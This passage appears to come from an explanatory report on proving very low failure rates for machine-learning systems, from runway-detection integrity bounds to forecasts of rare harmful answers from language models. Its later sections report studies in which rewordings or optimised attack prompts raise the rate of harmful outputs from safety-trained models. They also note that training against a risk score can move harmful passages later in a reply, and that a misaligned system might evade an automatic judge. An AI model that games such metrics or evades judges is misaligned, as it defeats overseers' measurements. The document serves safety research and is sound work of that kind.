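| 1 in 1,000 | 6 in a million | 60% | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| 1.3 in 1,000 | 10.1 in a million | 101% | None | None |

A tenfold increase in the fault rate p makes the bound at most 15% larger, but once p exceeds about 1.3 in 1,000, double faults alone use up the whole budget and no finite bound can meet the requirement. The aircraft's software would not detect this, because it calculates with the rate its developers entered. It would go on producing the same bounds, which would no longer be valid.

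Adding points tightens the bound but creates more pairs. Twenty points form 190 pairs, so double faults use up 19% of the budget at the assumed fault rate and all of it at a rate of about 2.3 in 10,000. The software can avoid this by monitoring double faults too, which is possible with five or more points. This makes the bound larger, but the researchers found that the increase shrinks as points are added. With 20 points, monitoring double faults would raise the highest tolerable fault rate to about 2 in 1,000.

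With the stricter budget of one in ten million used for an LPV-200 approach, the four-corner system would have little margin. Double faults would use 60% of that budget at the assumed fault rate, and all of it if the rate were 1.3 in 10,000.

These calculations also assume that a fault in one corner does not make a fault in another more likely. Glare or fog could easily affect several corners at once. Valentin and colleagues note that their test becomes weaker as the corners' errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. This could plausibly happen at an airport with two parallel runways of the same size. If the network picks out all four corners of the wrong runway, the corners agree and the computed position is off by the distance between the runways. According to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with at least two runways handle 80%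 of commercial air traffic.

The runway's coordinates can also be wrong. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open worldwide database of runway corners and found that it was usually off by a few metres, sometimes more where crews had renewed the markings. A certified landing system would presumably use better surveys, but its developers would still have to include survey errors in the bound.

### Can monitors filter out the network's errors?

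Developers could try to lower the fault rate by rejecting doubtful images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the first stage of a landing system, which draws a box around the runway. The small network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic images, which shows that an ordinary detector can be far from one error in 1,000. The 20% figure doesn't estimate how often a network misidentifies a corner, because a box counted as wrong unless it closely matched the true one, and some images showed situations outside the system's intended use.

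The researchers added three monitors. One checked whether the aircraft was inside the approach path for which they had designed the system. Another compared simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The last compared values inside the network with those that accompany correct detections. Together they rejected about half of the images on which the network was wrong. They also rejected images on which it was right, and these made up 31% of all images. By calculation, 59% of the images passed, and the network was still wrong on about 18% of those, hardly better than its error rate without the monitors.

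The monitors did better on images that the researchers had deliberately degraded. With moderate blur, for instance, the network was wrong on 42% of images, and the monitor for image properties rejected all of them. It also rejected every image the network got right, so the system would have given no answers at all. The monitor inside the network was much less useful on degraded images. Under the strongest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and this monitor caught only about one in 17 of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors currently reduce availability too much for safety-critical systems.

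Networks can also assist a satellite receiver without measuring the position themselves. *Point-Supervised Visual Learning for GNSS Measurement Quality Assessment* (2026) uses camera images to predict the probability that each satellite signal is faulty. A signal with a predicted fault probability of 80% gets a weight of 0.2. Unlike the runway method, this gives each measurement its own fault probability, but that probability comes from a network and would need calibration before anyone could use it in a risk budget.

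### An earlier attempt without a list of faults

Five years before the runway paper, Gupta and Gao tried a more direct method for cars in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021). Their network compared a camera image with a three-dimensional laser map and estimated how far the car was from its supposed position. They ran it for 24 slightly different starting positions, combined the results into one probability distribution, and took the protection level from its tails. The size of the bound depended entirely on what the network had learned, because the method used no list of faults and no geometric check.

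On a drive not used for training, the sideways bound was too small in about 1% of cases, which matched their target. When they used only the network's estimate of its own output's variance, the bound was too small in 5% of cases. Their method did not work for targets below 1%, where either the bounds failed about as often as before, or the bounds and false alarms increased sharply. The false-alarm rate for sideways position was already 47%, using their own weighted definition and a limit of 0.85 metres.

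A risk of 1% is a thousand times the budget in the runway simulation. Gupta and Gao suspected that their uncertainty estimate was not accurate that far into the tail. The runway method depends less on the accuracy of the network's uncertainty estimates, because geometry limits the damage from a fault that those estimates do not reflect. It still needs the estimates to be accurate for ordinary errors, and it needs a fault rate.

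### Does a language model's answer meet the conditions?

The satellite method works for runway images because a known formula connects the measurements to the position, there are more measurements than unknowns, and the error is a distance in metres that an engineer can compare with a limit. Other positioning systems share these properties. The survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) notes that mobile phone network standards now include an integrity framework for positioning.

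Suppose someone asks a language model how many people live in a certain town. The answer is a number, so the user could set a 5% limit on its error. But one answer for one unknown leaves no extra measurement to check it against, just as four satellites leave a receiver with none. The user could ask five times, but all five answers come from the same model and may repeat an outdated census figure from its training data. Other models may have learned the same figure from the same web pages. This is like the five instruments that share one fault, for which no finite bound exists.

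The errors in many answers have no numerical size. A contract summary may leave out a clause, and medical advice may be dangerous, but neither is wrong by some number of units. For such answers, developers can bound only an error rate.

Some tasks come closer to the runway case. For example, a model might copy ten items and their total from a company's accounts into a spreadsheet. The items must add up to the total, so there is a known formula and one spare measurement. If only one of the 11 figures is wrong, the sum is off by the full amount of the error and a simple program can detect it, but two errors could cancel out. If each figure has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of two or more errors is about 55p², because 11 figures form 55 pairs. If a developer counted every double error against a risk budget of one in 100,000, as the runway algorithm does, the model could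 miscopy at most about 4 figures in 10,000. The developer would have to measure that rate, and errors in neighbouring figures may not be independent.

A statistical method called conformal prediction can also give a guarantee, without a formula or spare measurements. It replaces a single output with a set of candidates that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *SafePath* (2025) applies it to a language model that plans routes for an autonomous vehicle, and *Conformal Prediction for Indoor Positioning with Correctness Coverage Guarantees* (2025) does something similar for positions inside buildings. These guarantees require exchangeability, the assumption that test cases and later cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability, rather than a list of faults and their rates. They limit how often the output is wrong on average, but not how far off a particular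 answer could be if an error has gone unnoticed.

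## How low an error rate can testing alone establish?

The runway bound assumes that each corner is faulty in only one of 10,000 images, and the model copying accounts could miscopy at most about 4 figures in 10,000. When failures are this rare, even a fairly large test may produce none. Such a result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### What a test without failures shows

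Suppose a system passes n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of passing any one test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n tests without a failure, developers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests, for example, the bound is 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/n.

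Even if a runway network had placed a given corner correctly in all 1,261 of Valentin and colleagues' validation images, the fault rate for that corner could be as high as one in 420. Supporting the assumed rate of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 images without a fault.

If the test does turn up failures, developers can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, the calculation that gave 0.63% for 2 errors in 1,000 tests. For low failure rates, it works out as follows:

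| Failures | 95% upper bound after n tests | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Observed failure rate in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 | 0.06% |

Developers have to choose a row of the table before they start testing. Suppose they plan 3,000 tests, see one failure, and continue to 4,700 because the table allows one failure for that many tests. This gives a bad system two chances to pass. If its failure rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance of accepting it rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

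A good system can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. So a system has to be much better than required before its developers can expect to prove it meets the limit.

### Rates that are too low to test

The integrity risk budget for a satellite-guided landing is one in ten million per approach. To demonstrate this by flight testing, an aircraft would have to fly about 30 million approaches without a failure, which at 50 a day would take more than 1,600 years. Simulated approaches are much faster, but the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles real flight.

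For the most serious failures, requirements are stricter still. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, establishing this through testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies of the system running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

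In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli used this kind of arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also found that reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, still require excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only relatively modest reliability levels can be claimed with scientific justification.

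Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did the same calculation for driverless cars in 2016. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses their study as a benchmark. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that driverless cars are at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. If the cars' rate of fatal accidents is 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing that they are safer takes about 5 billion miles, during which about 43 people would die.

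A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, while 5,000 cars would need three months. A large company could therefore establish this rate by testing, but it would have to put thousands of cars on public roads before it had the evidence meant to support that decision.

### How aviation justifies such rates

Aviation engineers estimate how often hardware fails and combine these estimates to calculate how often a whole function will fail. But aviation guidelines deliberately avoid assigning a failure probability to software, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Instead, they require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would have more serious effects.

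In the process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers identify the hazards, write safety requirements that address them, and check that the finished software meets those requirements. They check it mostly through code reviews, automated analysis and testing, but they also understand how the software works. The design also has to ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents involving software in modern aircraft have come from the requirements themselves, and none from software that failed to meet them. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, did not address the hazard of one faulty sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow.

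That record is strong evidence for the method, but it does not give a measured failure rate for any particular program. It also comes from software that people wrote and can inspect.

Testing redundant computers separately can establish a low joint failure rate only if the computers fail independently. If two independent computers each fail once in 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could establish each computer's rate with about 95,000 hours of testing, which is feasible with enough copies. But if one in 1,000 of these failures affects both computers at once, the joint rate is over 30 times higher. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates. To show directly that both computers fail together no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to observe the pair for 3 billion hours.

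### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them count this knowledge as evidence. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results.

A prior has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, but nobody has evidence that detailed. One common choice is to treat all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This implies a 90% chance that the system fails more than a tenth of the time, which no engineer would believe about a car that is ready for road tests. Zhao and colleagues warn that when tests produce few or no failures, such unjustified assumptions can strongly influence the conclusion.

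Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only part of a prior. The engineers state the beliefs they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the design target. Many priors are consistent with that statement. The method searches all of them and reports the least favourable conclusion, which is the lowest confidence that the stated belief and the test results allow.

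When there are no failures, the worst prior is simple. It puts all the probability on two failure rates, the design target ε and a rate just above the required limit p. A system at the second rate does not meet the requirement, but is as likely to pass the tests as any such system can be. If the prior confidence in the design target is θ, the confidence that the system meets the limit after n clean tests is:

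θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND example. The limit is the human fatality rate, and the company aims for a rate 100 times lower. If the engineers are 90% confident that they have reached this target, the odds are 9 to 1 before any road tests. 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the tests only have to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. This takes 69 million miles without a fatality, a quarter of the RAND figure. With a prior confidence of only 10%, the odds have to improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

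The term "95% confidence" has a different meaning in each approach. In the RAND calculation, it means that a car more dangerous than a human driver has at most a 5% chance of passing. In the Bayesian calculation, it means that the probability that the tested car is no more dangerous than a human driver is at least 95%, given the stated beliefs.

The saving of 206 million miles comes entirely from the prior, so the prior needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks, and finding what fraction of them later turned out to be as safe as intended. Simulations can add to this evidence, as can a simple backup system that stops the car and can be verified by conventional methods. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) also mention successful operation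 in other environments and the quality of the development process.

This requirement is hard to meet for the driverless car because the target is one fatality in about 9 billion miles, and no comparable system has a long enough record to show that it reached such a rate. The confidence would have to come mostly from the backup system. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the target, however many miles the cars drive, because the worst prior puts no probability on a lower rate.

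The worst prior is also specific to one claim. Engineers who reuse it for a different claim, such as one about the expected failure rate, can get a result that is too optimistic.

### What one failure does to the conclusion

Conservative Bayesian inference can give very pessimistic results after a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. In their example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, which gives 95% confidence in a bound on its failure rate, and then fails once.

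If the log records only that a failure occurred, the monitor must make about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain that confidence. If the log also records which kind of failure occurred, the monitor must make about 10 trillion, provided the engineers can justify a tiny minimum rate for each kind. If they can justify a minimum only for the two kinds combined, no number of correct decisions is enough. Under the worst prior, a monitor that meets the bound would never make this kind of error, so a single case proves that the monitor does not meet the bound.

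A more detailed log can make the conclusion less favourable because, as Salako and Muhammad argue, the method is conservative only about the evidence it includes. An engineer who leaves out the type of failure can get a far more optimistic answer and mistake it for a worst case.

### When the tested system is a learned model

The rule of three assumes independent tests, correct verdicts, a system that stays the same, and test cases that resemble the cases that arise in use. All four are harder to satisfy for a learned model.

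Developers often test models on video or on logs from long drives, where neighbouring cases are nearly identical. Suppose a test has a million frames from 1,000 drives, and the model gets either all or none of the frames in a drive right. The test then has only 1,000 independent cases. If the model made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 3 in 1,000, rather than the 3 in a million that a million independent frames would give.

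More data doesn't necessarily justify more confidence. Salako and Muhammad calculated how confident an engineer can be that a system's failure rate is below 1% when there is some doubt about whether the test outcomes are independent. As tests without failures accumulated, the lowest justifiable confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the system is very reliable, or that it has been operating in easy conditions that happen to last a long time. Once the run is long enough, even a small initial doubt about independence makes the second explanation more likely in the worst case.

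The verdicts can also be wrong. If reviewers overlook half of all failures, finding none in n tests supports a bound of only 6/n. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 30,000 times in 30 million tests, and somebody must recheck each case. Errors shared by the model and the labels are the worst. If a faint pedestrian is missing from the labels and the model misses it too, the test records a success, and no number of further tests will reveal the problem. Developers who want to establish a failure rate of one in ten million therefore need labels that hide failures in fewer than one in ten million cases.

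For some decisions, nobody can observe the right answer. If a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may or may not have been necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking to label the decision right or wrong. Their statistics do not account for errors in these labels.

Developers also change their models often. Strictly speaking, a test covers only the tested version, because retraining can introduce errors in cases that the old version handled correctly. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence carries over if the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version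 needed, because the engineers strongly believed beforehand that the old version met its design target but believe only that the new one is probably no worse. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

Finally, the test cases may not resemble those in use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests, of which only 10 took place at night. Passing those 10 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at night. If a fifth of its actual use is at night, the model could fail more than 5% of the time overall, although the rule of three appears to guarantee less than 0.3%. The mix of cases can also change after release, so that even a well-chosen test no longer represents actual use.

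### A network's error rate within a failure budget

A system can sometimes meet its error limit even if the network it uses is wrong much more often. Pai gives the example of a network that looks for No Entry signs in images from a taxiing aircraft, so that the system can warn the pilots before they enter a restricted area. Under the safety analysis, the system may miss a sign in at most one of 5,000 taxi operations. Each sign appears in 12 images, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6.

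If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and these misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is about one in 20,000. The system then meets its budget, and would still meet it at miss rates up to 12.4%.

Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to measure the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with a one in 1,000 chance of a larger error. He notes that his formula is pessimistic. With a binomial bound, about 1,800 images would be enough to establish with 99.9% confidence that the miss rate is below 12.4%, provided the network missed no more than 10% of them. Testing the whole system directly would take 15,000 taxi operations without a missed sign, which would give only 95% confidence.

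This saving comes from assuming independence, and Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not independent. He uses the assumption only to set the requirements, and says that developers must check them on realistic, correlated data. If glare hid the sign in all 12 images in one of every 1,000 taxi operations, the system would exceed its budget fivefold. Yet the network's miss rate per image would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, which a test on individual images would hardly detect.

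This case is also relatively undemanding, because the pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves and the safety analysis classes a failure of the warning as minor.

### Checking the model from outside

Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that testing is not enough for AI, because engineers also need to know how a system works and how it fails. Engineers mostly lack this knowledge for learned models, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating the model as an untrusted black box and having a separate component, called a guard, check its outputs during use.

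Their argument is most convincing for very low failure rates. If one error in 1,000 is tolerable, then 3,000 independent and realistic cases without an error are good evidence that the model meets that limit, whether or not anyone understands how it works. For a limit of one error in a million, developers would need 3 million such cases, so adding a guard looks attractive. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those errors, the combined error rate is one in a million.

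But to show by testing that the guard is this good, the developers would need to see it catch 3,000 of the model's errors without missing any. The model produces one error in 1,000 cases, so they would again have to run 3 million cases. The guard saves testing only if they can produce realistic errors on purpose or establish in another way that it works. This is a good reason to build guards from conventional software where possible, since engineers can inspect and verify such software.

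Some tasks allow this, because checking an answer can be much simpler than finding it. But a guard that has to recognise objects in camera images will probably need a neural network too, and may then make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby consider general-purpose language models harder still, because it is difficult even to specify a correct result for much of the office work people give them.

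## Can failures too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

When a system fails too rarely for its developers to count failures, they can try to learn more from each test. In importance sampling, they test an altered system that fails more often and correct for the alteration afterwards. With extreme value theory, they score how close the system comes to failing on each test case and extrapolate from the highest scores to rarer cases. Both methods can give good estimates for language models, but a stopping rule needs an upper bound on the failure rate, and a method that is right on average can still give an estimate far too low.

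### How a small failure rate grows with use

If a system fails with probability p on each query, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of one in a million, this gives:

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |

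*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 2,500 failures a day.

For a system to have a 95% chance of answering n queries in use without a failure, its failure rate has to be below about 0.05/n. By the rule of three, developers would need about 58n tests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

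The failure probabilities of n queries, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, usually differ. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the aggregate risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If each of 100,000 queries has a failure probability of one in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63%. It is also 63% if one query has a failure probability of 63% and the others never fail. A developer who tried 1,000 of these queries once each would very probably see no failure in either case.

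### Sampling from a system that fails more often

To estimate a failure rate p by counting, with a standard error of 10%, developers need about 100/p runs. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is a million runs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, use importance sampling to reduce this number. For a language model, the developers take k answers x₁ to xₖ from an altered model and calculate:

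estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a failure and 0 for any other answer, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives it. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. If the altered model gives a failing answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

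Suppose a model can fail on some query by giving answer A or answer B, and the developers take 500 answers from the altered model:

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected number in 500 | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 | 50 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |

The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct failure rate of one in 10,000. The standard error is about 11% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision by sampling from the original model would take about 860,000 answers, and a sample of only 500 would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

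Language models suit this method because they generate text in small steps, each with a known probability, so developers can calculate p(x) and q(x) exactly. This calculation requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models.

### Rare harmful answers from language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how often rare failures occur without altering anything. They gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models with safety training. For each request, they collected one answer built from the model's most probable words, then 10,000 random answers. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

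| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer such errors, at least on that model's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned system might produce harmful answers that a judge does not recognise.

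They then estimated the same probabilities with importance sampling, using a version of each model altered to comply with harmful requests more often. A stronger alteration produces more failures but also makes the weights more uneven and the estimate less precise, so they used a tenth of the requests to look for a strength that balanced the two effects. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

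The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. At a probability of one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers would contain about one harmful answer, and a single harmful answer is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The brute-force figure is too uncertain to show whether the importance-sampling estimate is accurate. The comparison also excludes requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful answers.

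Angell and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. The method was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours. All their tests used a single question and a model without a separate reasoning stage. They describe how to extend the formula to conversations, but the weights of successive answers multiply, so the combined weights could become very uneven in a long conversation.

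### The same request in other words

A precise estimate for one query may be of little use for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to break the safety training. The rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

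The highest of 25 estimates could be high partly by chance, so the researchers checked 100 of the requests with ordinary sampling. When Phi-4 answered each prompt 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and 31% of the worst rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 11% and 61%.

Developers therefore have to estimate how failure probabilities vary over all the queries that users might send. Angell and colleagues did this by randomly assigning 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and treating the rest as future queries. If F is the share of evaluation queries whose failure probability is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a failure probability above it is 1 − F^n. For example, if F is 99.9%, the chance is 63% for 1,000 new queries.

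They found that these forecasts matched the held-out queries well at different thresholds. The test was relatively easy because nearly every request had rewordings in both sets, so the "future" queries contained new wordings but hardly any new topics. The formula also does not extrapolate. If no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast risk is zero, however many queries users send.

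### Extending the upper tail

Jones and colleagues do extrapolate. For each evaluation query, they measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions the highest scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it:

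ψ(n) = c + d · log n

Here ψ(n) is the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and c and d come from the fit. On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the line continues the pattern:

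| Rarity of the query | Failure probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Extrapolation magnifies small measurement errors. If the second measured probability were one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the last forecast would be one in 340 instead of one in 60. Fitting the line to ten points makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues note that it remains sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set.

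Their main test used up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both before and after safety training. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To save computation, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

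The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with an evaluation set of 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000.

Across all set sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Multiplying every forecast by ten would therefore not produce safe limits.

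The method did better in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, although the researchers extrapolated to at most 10,000 queries. When the highest probability was below 50% in evaluation but above 50% in later use, the forecasts missed this 25% of the time. By comparison, a 95% upper bound may be too low in at most 5% of cases.

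### When the evaluation set lacks a kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the same forecast to toxic prompts from real users. They derived their risk score from the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

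They divide the forecast's error into three parts. Random variation in the highest evaluation scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. The tail may also curve, so the straight line can end up above or below it. Deployment may also include a rare and dangerous kind of query that the evaluation set happens to lack, which makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

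More sophisticated statistics cannot solve this last problem. If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method can predict the rare scores from the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its highest scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on test sets not used for training and changed the model very little. They warn that the training may lower a model's scores without making it safer, for example by moving a harmful passage to later in its reply. They recommend checking the model with measurements not used in the training.

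### Failures that the altered model does not produce

Importance sampling can similarly underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the model in the worked example can also fail by giving answer C, with a probability of three in 10,000, which brings its true failure rate to four in 10,000. If the alteration happens to make the model give C only once in a million answers, a sample of 500 will almost certainly not contain it, and the estimate will stay at one in 10,000.

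The estimator is still unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. About one sample in 2,000 would contain answer C, with a weight of 300, and the estimate would then jump to 60%. These overestimates balance the usual underestimate, but a developer who takes only one sample will probably get the underestimate.

An estimated failure rate can be far too low even when its calculated standard error is small. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simple case, in which a quantity follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails if it is too high or too low. Suppose the system fails above 4 or below −3, and the engineer samples only around 4. The true failure rate is about 0.14%, but the estimate will be about 0.003%, some 44 times too low. With 1,000 samples, the calculated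 standard error would be only about 7% of that estimate.

Liu and colleagues tested the method of Angell and colleagues against an alternative of their own that does not alter the model. They generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals. They then copy unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in a failure and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the estimate remains unbiased. Each method had 1,024 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, and the results are averages over five runs:

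| Kind of request | 10,000 ordinary answers | Altered model | Copying unfinished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Liu and colleagues were comparing their own method with a competitor's, and none of these failures is very rare. Still, two of the three estimates from the altered model were well below the brute-force figures.

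In another test, they widened the definition of a failure after taking the samples. The altered model, which they had chosen for failures under the old definition, now gave an estimate that was 58% too low. Their own method remained within about 14% of the true rate. This matters because developers often revise their definition of harm.

### What a valid upper bound would need

Suppose engineers could prove that the altered model produces every kind of failure at least 100 times as often as the original. If 500 answers from the altered model contained no failure, the engineers could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.6%, and therefore that the original's is below 0.006%. Testing the original directly would require 50,000 answers without a failure to establish the same bound.

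It is hard to prove that the altered model gives every kind of failure at least as often as the original does. Each model's probabilities add up to 100%, so if the altered model gives some answers more often, it must give others less often, and those could include failures. Angell and colleagues mix some of the original's probabilities into the altered model's at each step, so that it can give every answer the original can. But this guarantee weakens quickly as answers get longer. If half of the probability at each step comes from the original, the altered model could give a particular 20-step answer about a million times less often than the original does.

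The engineers could instead take half of the 500 answers from the unaltered model. Those 250 answers would give a valid bound for any kind of failure. If they contained no failure, the bound would be 1.2%, twice as high as if all 500 had come from the unaltered model.

For some simpler systems, engineers can cover every failure. Bai and colleagues study small neural networks and random forests (many decision trees combined) whose inputs follow a known normal distribution. The outputs of these predictors consist of linear pieces, so an optimisation program can find the most probable failing input, rule out the region beyond it and search again until no failing inputs remain. The engineers then sample around all the points the program has found.

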